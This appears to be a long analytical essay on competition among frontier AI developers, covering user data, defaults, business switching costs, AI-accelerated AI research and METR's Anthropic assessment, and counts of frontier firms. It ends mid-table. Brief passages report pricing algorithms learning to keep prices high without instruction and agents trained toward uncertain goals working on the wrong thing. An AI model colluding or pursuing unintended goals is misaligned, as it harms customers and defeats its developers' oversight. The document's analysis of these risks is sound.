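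Real-time learning from users has since become possible for some products. In 2025 Cursor, which makes a popular program for writing code with AI, described such a system for Tab, its model that suggests the programmer's next edit. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor retrained it several times a day on whether users accepted its suggestions. One new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Learning this quickly meets the speed condition that Hopkins and colleagues described. However, Cursor didn't report how well the method would have worked with a tenth of the data, so we can't tell whether a smaller rival could have done the same.

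Cursor's case also shows that the useful data may belong to a company that doesn't train frontier models. Cursor sees how programmers accept, correct or discard a model's work. According to Sacra, Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. An application company can therefore combine its own usage data with a model that another company paid heavily to train, which weakens the link between having many users and being a frontier developer.

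Developers can improve models without user data when the problems have checkable answers. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by trial and error, with no human ratings of its answers. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. This supports Goldstein and Salib's claim that environments built for training now matter more than user data, at least in mathematics and programming. It is weaker evidence about work such as writing a legal memo, where no program can reliably decide whether an answer is correct. A developer could hire lawyers to judge the answers or ask another model to do it, but a customer who edits a draft and sends it to a client provides similar information for free.

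Anthropic evidently thinks such information is worth having. In August 2025 it started asking consumers to let it train on their chats and coding sessions, and extended the storage period from 30 days to five years for those who agreed. The request risked annoying people who care about privacy, so Anthropic presumably expected a real benefit. But the new terms didn't cover business customers, whose data Anthropic doesn't train on by default. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprises paying by use. A developer may therefore get the least training data from the work that earns it the most revenue.

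Comparing developers also suggests that the total number of users matters little. OpenAI has had by far the most popular chatbot since 2022, yet Anthropic overtook it in revenue with far fewer users, and Moonshot has come close to both in some kinds of coding. These comparisons don't rule out that data from particular kinds of users improves models. Anthropic may have benefited from having many programmers among its users, and Moonshot may have gained some of the same benefit through distillation.

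On present evidence, additional user data improves a model's general ability by less and less, and the gains probably start shrinking early. They may last longer for rare, difficult work without checkable answers, and for assistants that adapt to one person. A developer could settle much of this by repeating the search-engine experiment with a language model. It would train three versions of the same model, one on all of its usage data, one on a tenth and one on none, and compare them on long jobs that customers pay for. If the version trained on a tenth did nearly as well as the one trained on everything, a rival with a tenth as many users would be at little disadvantage from having less data.

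### What defaults do

Users may stay with a service even if it learns nothing from them. The best evidence on why they stay comes from web search, where people can switch for free and most still use Google. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran a field experiment with American desktop users to separate the possible reasons.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
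| Google users had to choose a search engine | Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points |
| Google users accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks | 33% preferred to keep using it |
| Researchers changed the default from Google to Bing | Many users didn't switch back |

The first result suggests that most people stay with Google for reasons other than the effort of changing a setting. Many expect Bing to be worse and revise that opinion after using it, while others pay little attention to which search engine they have. In the model that Allcott and colleagues fitted to these results, correcting people's beliefs and removing the other obstacles would raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points, a substantial gain that would still leave Google well ahead.

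ChatGPT's early growth suggests that defaults mattered less for chatbots. OpenAI owned no phone, browser or search engine, so people had to seek out its website or app. Korinek and Vipra reported that by November 2024 users would have preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55 per cent of the time, yet OpenAI still had a significant lead in users and revenue because it had been first. A familiar name may give a chatbot an advantage similar to the one a search engine gets from default placement.

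Companies that own widely used software can offer their AI inside it, but this has worked unevenly. Microsoft said in January 2026 that businesses had bought 15 million seats for its Copilot assistant, about 3 per cent of the more than 450 million seats for the office software that Copilot works with. Copilot cost extra, so the share reflects how many buyers thought it worth the price and would presumably be higher if Microsoft included it free.

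A firm with good distribution can also use it to offer other developers' models. Microsoft added Anthropic's models to Copilot in 2025, and Apple agreed in January 2026 to use Google's Gemini for a new version of Siri. Such deals let a developer reach hundreds of millions of people without building a phone or an office suite, but the distributor can demand a share of the income and may choose another developer when the contract ends.

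### The search ruling and AI

The court case over Google's default payments has also shaped the market for AI assistants. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely through contracts that made it the exclusive default on phones and browsers. In his remedies decision on 2 September 2025, he refused the US government's requests to make Google sell its Chrome browser and stop paying for default placement.

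AI was an important part of his reasoning. He noted that chatbot developers were better placed, financially and technically, to compete with Google than almost any traditional search company had been in decades. He was therefore reluctant to reshape a market that new technology might open up anyway. He also wanted to prevent Google from using its power in search to dominate AI, so he applied several of the restrictions to its AI products.

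| Practice | Decision |
|---|---|
| Exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app | Not allowed |
| Requiring a phone maker to take Gemini in order to get the Play Store | Not allowed |
| Stopping a partner from also offering a rival's AI product | Not allowed |
| Paying a partner to preload Gemini or give it a prominent place | Allowed, but a deal can't tie payment to keeping it there for more than a year |
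| Keeping all search data private | Google must share parts of its index and some user-interaction data with qualified competitors |

A rival can therefore bid for the same places every year, though it may still lose because Google can afford to pay more than a small developer.

The order to share data treats user data as a source of market power in search. In *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright warn that mandatory sharing can hurt customers overall. In their model, helping the weaker firm learn generally benefits customers, but a firm that expects to have to share its data gains less from attracting users and so offers them less. This objection is weaker for data that Google has already collected, because a later order can't change what it offered people in the past. Google appealed the ruling in January 2026.

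### Whether Google's reach became use

Sacra considers distribution one of Google's main advantages over Anthropic, and lists Search, Workspace (Google's office software), Android and Chrome as places where Google can put Gemini. The number of Gemini users has grown quickly.

| Service | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app, monthly users | 650 million | more than 1 billion | about 54% |
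| ChatGPT in 2025, all OpenAI products in 2026, weekly users | more than 800 million | 1.2 billion | about 50% |

Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave its latest figure in October 2026, and OpenAI gave its own in September. Someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but appears in only one of the four or so weekly counts, so Gemini would have fewer than a billion users on OpenAI's weekly measure. OpenAI's 2026 figure covers more than ChatGPT, but Sacra reports that ChatGPT alone had passed a billion weekly users by August.

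Google's reach has given it a very large audience but hasn't reduced OpenAI's lead by much in a year. Even that small reduction can't be credited to distribution alone, because Google's models also improved and some people would have sought out Gemini wherever Google put it. The app figure also leaves out people who read AI-written answers in ordinary Google searches. If people read those answers instead of asking ChatGPT, the app figure understates how much Google's reach matters.

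User numbers aren't a good guide to income. Meta said in May 2025 that a billion people a month were using its assistant, which it had placed in WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, but Meta didn't become a leader in paid AI services. Most paying customers in Egan and colleagues' card data were OpenAI's. Advertising could make free users more valuable. OpenAI has tested ads in ChatGPT's free version and its low-priced Go plan. If the ads sell well, a large audience will help pay for training even when few people subscribe.

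### Business customers and what keeps them

Businesses have changed their preferred supplier within a couple of years. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, surveys companies about what they spend on access to language models. It estimated that OpenAI's share of this spending fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 per cent and Google's from 7 to 21. Menlo's investment in Anthropic is a reason for some caution about the exact shares, but Anthropic's later revenue makes it believable that it overtook OpenAI.

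Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth has since slowed, from 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to Anthropic's models being weaker for a time relative to its rivals'. People disliked several versions of Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions worries about how Anthropic stores data from its Fable model, and possible seasonal effects. Shortages of compute may have contributed too. The slowdown suggests that business customers send new work to whichever developer has the better model at the time, though growth of 47 per cent in a quarter does not indicate that customers left in large numbers.

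Kahn reports that customers' contracts often let them reduce or end their use with little or no notice. Sacra puts Anthropic's contracted future revenue at $13.8 billion at the end of September, which is about 75 days of sales at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic has been offering large customers lower token prices if they agree to minimum spending over several years. Such deals would create a switching cost unrelated to the model's quality.

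Customers also face some technical switching costs. A company may have connected its files to an assistant, stored instructions for recurring work and adjusted its own software to one model's peculiarities. Hopkins and colleagues expected in 2023 that such adjustments could make it costly to move an application to a competing model. But common standards make the connections easier to move. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI systems to data and software, also works with OpenAI's and Google's products, so a company that has set up the links for Claude can reuse many of them with another model.

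Large buyers also want more than one supplier. Sacra says companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them after new releases. Anthropic risks driving customers away when it enters their markets. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

Sales channels and partnerships can win customers without necessarily keeping them. Anthropic sells through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, where companies already have accounts and approved contracts. It has a $200 million partnership with the data company Snowflake and has put an initial $100 million into a network of consulting and technology partners. Deloitte, one of the consulting partners, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. These arrangements are hard for a small newcomer to copy, but the clouds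 also sell rival models, and consultants can recommend whichever model suits the client.

AI agents could make switching easier still. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) notes that an agent may compare products more easily than a human buyer can, which would intensify competition. A company could use an agent to test each new model on the company's own work and send every job to the cheapest model that does it well. The paper also warns that agents may be systematically biased towards certain marketplaces. If the agent comes from a model developer or a cloud company, customers could end up using whatever it chooses by default.

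### Anthropic's largest customers

Two customers each provided 12 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million, according to a draft prospectus that Reuters saw. The prospectus didn't name them, but some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that Microsoft owns. Both products also offer rival developers' models.

Sacra reports that no customer accounted for more than 10 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, though the five largest together provided about 25 per cent. Customers outside the top five provided 79 per cent in the third quarter, so if the top five were the same throughout, their share fell to 21 per cent from roughly 29 per cent in the first half of the year.

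| Customers by spending over 12 months | Number | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | more than 11,900 | 74% |
| Less than $100,000 | about 40 million | 26% |

The larger customers spent about $2.2 million each on average, and the smaller ones about $230. Rijo reports that more than 1,900 customers spent over $1 million and about 250 spent over $10 million. Customers spending that much can afford to test several models and can negotiate over price, so habit and brand probably matter less to them than to someone with a $20 subscription.

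Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent. This measure usually compares a group of customers' current spending with the same group's spending a year earlier, so the figure would mean that they now spend about nine times as much. That is remarkable growth but poor evidence of loyalty. The figure would be the same if one customer in ten had left and each of the others spent ten times as much as before. Customers may also have increased their spending on OpenAI's models just as quickly. Better evidence would be the share of customers who left and the share of their AI budgets that the rest spent with Anthropic.

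### Why the shares disagree

Estimates of concentration differ widely depending on how market share is measured. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used OpenRouter data to calculate a Herfindahl index of 1,149 for 20 July 2026. The Information reported that Anthropic and OpenAI's share of AI start-ups' revenue had risen to 89 per cent. The last column below gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same level of concentration.

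| Measure | Date | Largest shares | Equal firms, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter | July 2026 | Largest provider 19%, no other reaches 16% | 8.7 |
| Businesses' spending on model access (Menlo) | 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 3.6 |
| AI start-ups' revenue | Split as in summer 2026 | Anthropic about 55%, OpenAI about 34% | 2.4 |

The start-up figure splits the 89 per cent between the two companies in proportion to their annualized revenues in July and August 2026. It leaves out Google and other established companies, so it overstates concentration in the whole market. The OpenRouter data understate concentration, because OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service designed to make switching easy and they use many cheap models. Chinese developers had about 66 per cent of the activity on OpenRouter in July. Akimitsu warns that the data cover a single platform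 at one point in time.

OpenRouter mainly shows what happens when customers can switch models with almost no effort or expense. Usage is spread across many developers, including some with little brand recognition or sales staff in the United States. Spending is more concentrated, partly because the leaders charge more per token and partly because their best models can do work that cheaper ones can't. A few firms can therefore earn most of the revenue even when customers can switch easily, as long as those firms keep producing the best models.

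### Who benefits when customers stay

In the consumer market, returns to distribution rise at first. A developer with a famous name or an app on every phone spends less to win each new user, and many users will never compare it with alternatives. But the advantage seems to have limits. Google has billions of users for its other products, yet roughly a year of heavy promotion did little to change its position relative to OpenAI. Among large businesses, returns look roughly constant. A developer needs a sales force and availability on the main cloud platforms to compete at all. Beyond that, a better model seems to matter more than a larger sales force.

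Switching costs protect weaker developers as well as the leader. In Sutton's model, firms spend heavily on quality because a small improvement wins customers from every rival. If half of each firm's customers never switch, the same improvement wins fewer customers, so firms have less reason to outspend one another and the market may have room for more of them. Newcomers are worse off because they start without loyal customers. Strong habits would therefore tend to preserve the present group of developers, including those that fall behind for a while. They would favour a single winner only if one developer had most of the customers when the habits formed. At present, OpenAI leads among consumers and Anthropic leads in revenue.

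The limits on Google's contracts may provide a good test of how much default placement affects consumers. When a yearly deal ends and a phone maker replaces Gemini with another assistant, researchers could compare how use changes on those phones and on phones that keep Gemini. If most people used whichever assistant came installed, default placement would be very valuable, and developers without a platform of their own would have to pay for it. For businesses, the best evidence would be how each customer divides its spending among developers before and after a major release. If a rival released a clearly better model and only a few per cent of that spending moved within six months, customers would be switching much less than their contracts allow.

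## Whether AI that does AI research makes a lead permanent

Low serving costs, user data and loyal customers seem to give a large developer advantages that level off. The advantage from using AI to do AI research might not, because a better model can help build its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of development to its models. The company expects that with enough compute, this trend will lead to a system that designs the next one alone, which it calls recursive self-improvement. This is the intelligence feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra thought could make a leader's advantage permanent.

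### Months and capability

Suppose two developers have equal compute, use the same methods and learn nothing from each other, but one started four months earlier. However much the leader's models speed up its research, the other developer gets the same help from its own models four months later. The lead stays at four months, but once progress speeds up, the same lag means a larger gap in capability, as it does with open-weight models.

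A small model shows what else is needed for the lead to grow or shrink. Let x be a developer's capability, measured in months of progress at the pace before AI helped with research, and set today's leader at zero. The leader's speed is 2 + bx, so it starts at twice the old pace. The follower's speed is

k(2 + bx) + λ × (the gap in capability).

Here b is how much research speeds up with each extra month's worth of capability, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The factor k is the effect of having less compute than the leader, and λ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by copying, hiring the leader's staff or training on its outputs. With equal compute, k is 1 and the gap changes at a rate of b − λ a month. It grows if b is larger than λ, stays the same if they are equal and shrinks if b is smaller.

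*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which progress is proportional to research compute to the power 0.45. A follower with half the leader's compute therefore has a k of 0.73. With b at 0.05, as in the table, the leader's speed rises from 2 to 3.6 times the old pace within a year. The follower starts 4.5 calendar months behind, which equals 8 months of progress at the old pace.

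| Follower's compute | Share of gap closed by copying each month | Capability gap after a year (8 at the start) | Lag after a year (4.5 months at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as leader's | None | 14.6 | 4.5 months |
| Half | None | 23.3 | 7.7 months |
| Same as leader's | 5% | 8.0 | 2.3 months |
| Same as leader's | 10% | 4.4 | 1.2 months |
| Half | 10% | 10.2 | 3.0 months |

The lead in months widens only in the second row, where the leader has more compute and the follower can't copy. In the last row, the follower falls further behind in capability, but its lag in months shrinks. A follower with half the compute has to close about 5 per cent of the gap every month to stay 4.5 months behind. The fairly steady lag of open-weight models is therefore compatible with a strong research loop at the leading developers.

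Nobody knows the value of b. If ideas get harder to find faster than models get better at finding them, b is negative and the capability gap shrinks even without copying. The assumed penalty for having less compute may also be too small. AI researchers run on chips too, so a developer with half as many chips may have fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments.

### What METR found at Anthropic

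METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on models, compute and headcount. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

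| Basis of METR's estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 other than Anthropic pulling away from its rivals. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

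METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic said it redacted information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If even a description of the evidence would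 help rivals, leaks between developers must matter a good deal, and Anthropic is trying to keep λ low.

The public also sees the models late. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. On public models alone, one could still argue that the only change of pace was a single jump with Claude Mythos. Comparisons of released models can therefore miss a lead that exists only inside a company.

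### Anthropic's index and its threshold

Anthropic has published a measure of how much of its research AI does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each was on a six-level scale from no AI to full autonomy.

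By August, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously. The rise is steep, but Claude supplied the ratings, and many tasks can move from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time. The index also measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. A post by Thomas Kwa on Anthropic's coding figures prompted a similar warning, that easier coding may let engineers test many more ideas without finding good ones much more often.

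Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and research by AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

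In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July.

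Anthropic then changed its position twice in two weeks. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in a 2 November amendment to its share prospectus that it might soon reach the threshold, and admitted that it had failed to notice an earlier large speed-up in time. In a further amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed from current models. So the announcement is partly a forecast, and it appears in a document meant to sell shares. METR's estimate is better evidence that the acceleration has already happened.

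Mowshowitz reads the original filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. The warning suggests that Anthropic expects at least one competitor to achieve recursive self-improvement. It doesn't establish that this decides who wins, since prospectuses list many ways to fail. Anthropic is also considering a change to its safety policy that would keep humans in charge of frontier development, which could slow its own self-improvement while others continue.

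### How far faster researchers get without more chips

In a software-only acceleration, AI keeps speeding up research even though the supply of compute grows no faster than before. The dispute is about how much faster research labour must become to double overall progress. Researchers can think of ideas and write code faster, but they still have to run experiments.

Cotra estimates how much research labour must speed up to double the pace of AI progress without faster growth in compute. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute contribute equally to finding better methods, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the necessary speed-up is about tenfold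 after some months at the higher pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

Cotra means that each researcher does ten days of work in one, which is worth far more than a team of ten. A rival probably couldn't match that speedup by hiring more people.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a lower figure and compares it with two others. The last column below assumes that progress scales as labour speed raised to a fixed power.

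| Source of estimate | Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Progress if labour speeds up tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | About 5 times | 2.7 times |
| AI Futures Project's model | About 8 times | 2.2 times |
| Cotra | About 10 times | 2.0 times |
| Anthropic, as Redwood Research interprets it | About 40 times | 1.5 times |

The estimates aren't strictly comparable, because Cotra's accounts for easy ideas having already been used up, but the gap between them is large enough to matter. At the low end, AI could strongly accelerate research with little extra compute, while at the high end the need to run experiments cancels most of the benefit.

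A fixed power may be too optimistic. Suppose half the time on a project is spent waiting for experiments that can't run faster. A tenfold speed-up of everything else makes the project 1.8 times as fast, and no speed-up of labour can make it more than twice as fast. Researchers might raise this limit by running smaller experiments or choosing them better, which is one reason people disagree about how high it is.

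Tadepalli argues that extra compute has already caused much of the acceleration at Anthropic. In his formula, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, Anthropic has good reason to raise research compute K-fold too, so that researchers can test the extra ideas. Progress then rises K-fold, with 55 per cent of the gain attributed to labour and 45 per cent to compute. Dividing METR's 80 per cent in the same way attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but training compute isn't the same as compute for experiments.

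The weak point is the assumption that additional compute costs the same per chip. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, says AI's share would return to 80 per cent only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. Anthropic's short-term compute in the third quarter seems to have cost about 40 to 50 per cent more than its long contracts, a much smaller increase, though the two measures aren't quite the same. Tadepalli may well be right that compute deserves more of the credit, but he calculated his split from an assumed formula, not from Anthropic's actual allocation of chips.

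*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details. Earlier forecasts also look too low. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Tadepalli uses, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

A compute bottleneck affects market structure mainly by changing which developers benefit from AI that does AI research. If experiments limit progress, the advantage goes to any developer that can buy enough chips, and Google and OpenAI are at least as well placed as Anthropic. If faster labour is enough to speed up progress, a lead of a few months matters more, and extra chips do less to help a rival catch up.

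### Rivals with the same tools

Anthropic's competitors are automating research too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was a few years away. If all three companies speed up at about the same rate, their ranking needn't change. Anthropic's recent history fits this better than it fits a lead that keeps growing. Its research pace roughly doubled over the year to October 2026, yet strong models from OpenAI may have slowed its growth that summer.

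However, copying may get harder. If the best internal models do the most valuable research, a leader has more reason to withhold them from followers that would distil them. But withholding them gives up revenue that would have paid for compute, so the leader can reduce λ only by giving up some of its advantage in k. Investors could make up the lost revenue for a while.

### Companies made of AI workers

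Research labs have traditionally stopped gaining from size partly because people are hard to coordinate. A developer that can run thousands of copies of its best model may not face the same limit. Hadfield and Koh ask how AI agents will affect firm size and market power, and give reasons why agents might coordinate better or worse than people. Agents may be able to read one another's source code, which allows commitments that people can't make. But their developers can't be sure what goals training has given them, so a large group of agents could work hard on the wrong thing.

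Hadfield and Koh also review experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to. Several developers run by AI agents that behave this way might compete less than one would expect from their number.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, turn the question of firm size into a formal model. All three work at Google DeepMind. They separate competence, which is skill at particular tasks, from coordination, which is how well workers build on one another's output. In their main example, a firm with m workers produces

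L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

per worker, where L is competence and y is coordination. The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work, which soon levels off. The last term is the net effect of working with more colleagues, and it reduces output per worker if y is below 1. The best size is then 1.75/(1 − y) − 1. That is 6 workers if y is 0.75, about 57 if it is 0.97 and 174 if it is 0.99. Competence doesn't appear in this formula, so making every worker twice as skilled doubles output but leaves the best size unchanged.

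Above a coordination level of 1, firms have no best size, because each additional worker makes the others more productive and a larger firm always has lower costs. One giant AI firm then supplies the whole market if demand is large enough to absorb its output. In a small market, the firm runs out of customers before it can use its advantage, and human firms can survive alongside mixed ones.

This is a different route to concentration from the research loop. All firms in the model can rent copies of the same AI, in any quantity, at a fixed price per copy. Entry is free, and active firms only break even. The giant firm therefore has no better AI than anyone else and earns no monopoly profit. Its position depends on size, and the model doesn't explain why one company rather than another would become the giant. A real developer with a secret AI model and scarce chips could do better than break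 even, so the assumptions probably understate the danger of lasting market power once such a firm exists.

Assuming a fixed price per copy has the opposite effect. If y is 1.05, a very large firm that grows tenfold gets only about 12 per cent more from each copy. It would lose that gain if its compute became 12 per cent more expensive as it grew, and Anthropic paid a premium several times that size for short-term compute. Chip shortages could therefore prevent a single giant firm from emerging even if its agents coordinated extremely well.

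Current systems seem to be below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of language models failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks because of misaligned agents, lost context and poor checking. In other tests, adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 per cent. OpenAI's Noam Brown attributes less than a tenth of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination between agents. Developers are working on coordination, though, and a lab whose agents crossed the threshold would get more than twice the research from twice the compute. In the model of the two developers, a compute disadvantage would then hurt the follower far more than it does with the 0.73 used there.

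### What to watch over the next year

Faster progress at the frontier can come from more than one developer improving at once, so it doesn't by itself show that anyone is extending a lead. Several developers shared in the acceleration that Epoch AI found from April 2024, which roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. The better measure is how many months the second and third developers take to reach a score the leader has already reached, based on when each company finished its model rather than when it released it.

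Suppose the nearest rival takes four months to match the leader's best model of December 2026. If it still takes about four months to match the leader's models of the following June and September, and both companies' scores are rising at twice the old pace, the whole industry has sped up. If the delay instead grows to six months and then eight while the rival's compute keeps pace with the leader's, the leader has a research advantage that its rival can't copy. A growing delay would be weaker evidence if the rival were short of chips, because compute alone could explain it. One late model could also produce a long delay, so the pattern should hold across several releases and more than one rival.

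Outsiders can't yet make this comparison, because the finishing dates and internal scores are private. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations continuing access to its data. METR or another evaluator would need similar access to OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's data, and would have to apply the same index to all three developers. Otherwise, outsiders can still use released models as a rougher test. A developer that holds back its best work may look level with its rivals for months, but it should be able to follow each rival's release almost at once with a clearly better model.

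## How many independent frontier developers to expect

Whether a developer counts as frontier also depends on how far it trails the leader. A simple rule is to count it if its best model matches what the world's best model could do six months earlier.

| End of year | Clearly meets the rule | Borderline |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | Google |
| 2024 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI | Meta, DeepSeek |
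| 2025 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI | The best Chinese open-weight developer |
| 2026 (early December) | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Moonshot, Amazon, SpaceXAI, Meta |

In December 2023 GPT-4 was nine months old, and only Google's Gemini Ultra, which was not yet on sale, came close to it. A year later four developers were close together at the top of the LMSYS leaderboard. The list of developers clearly at the frontier has changed little since then, but more developers are now borderline cases.

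Moonshot and Amazon both qualify on Raschka's December measurements, Amazon by only about six days. Neither would qualify on private tests if their models trail by the usual eight to ten months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) lists SpaceXAI (the former xAI, now part of SpaceX) and Meta among the five developers with the most compute, but notes that these five aren't necessarily the leaders in quality and describes Meta as trying to catch up. The count for late 2026 is therefore between three and seven. A three-month rule would exclude Moonshot by a couple of days, and a nine-month rule would probably add DeepSeek and Z.ai.

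### Who has survived so far

Stigler's survivor technique estimates efficient size from changes in market share. It can be applied roughly to Menlo Ventures' figures for business spending on model access. Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic and Google roughly tripled their shares, OpenAI lost almost half of its share, and the combined share of all other developers fell from 31 to 12 per cent.

Taken literally, these figures mean that OpenAI was too big, most of the others were too small, and Google's 7 per cent share in 2023 was enough for an efficient firm. The market would then have room for fourteen firms of that size.

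That is hard to believe, because neither of the firms that grew relied on AI revenue alone. Google also had advertising profits. By Parekh's figures, Anthropic took in about 63 cents for every dollar it spent on compute in 2025, and it then raised $95 billion from investors in two rounds in early 2026. Two years is also short enough that one good coding model could produce most of the change.

Even the revenue figures are hard to compare. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that when a cloud company resells Claude, Anthropic books the whole price as revenue and pays the cloud company for compute, plus a share of sales. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20 per cent of sales of its own models through cloud companies. A survivor test on the two companies' reported revenue would partly measure this difference in accounting.

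Exits offer little more evidence. No developer that clearly met the six-month rule has gone out of business, and xAI remained under Musk's control when it moved into SpaceX. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, which lost their founders to larger companies in 2024, never clearly met the rule. The test should become more informative as developers start to cover their own costs. According to Sacra, Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025.

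### Twenty developers or two countries

The Herfindahl index varies widely depending on what one counts. Akimitsu calculates it for several stages of the AI supply chain, from models back to minerals. The last column below gives the number of equal-sized participants that would produce the same index.

| What the shares measure | Date | Herfindahl index | Equal participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released, by developer | 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
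| Frontier models released, by country | 2023 | 2,977 | 3.4 |
| Frontier models released, by country | January to July 2026 | 5,539 | 1.8 |
| Fast memory for AI chips, by supplier | 2025 | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging, by supplier | 2025 | 8,100 | 1.2 |

The sample shows that many organisations can build large models, but not that twenty can compete at the top. By developer, the market looks very competitive: its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 490, well below the 1,800 above which US agencies call a market highly concentrated. But that index is calculated from the number of releases, so a minor model counts as much as a flagship. The sample also has 164 "frontier" models for 2025 alone, far more than could have been within six months of the best.

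The figure by country is more relevant to who could control the technology, but it is provisional and covers only 23 models. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries gives an index of exactly 5,539, and moving two models from the first country to the second would lower it to 4,934. The full-year data for 2025 are a safer guide. Chinese organisations released 79 models that year, American ones 68, and the rest of the world 17.

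### Who uses the chips

Compute is a better measure of who can stay at the frontier, because it limits both research and sales. Epoch AI estimates each leading developer's compute in December 2025 as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
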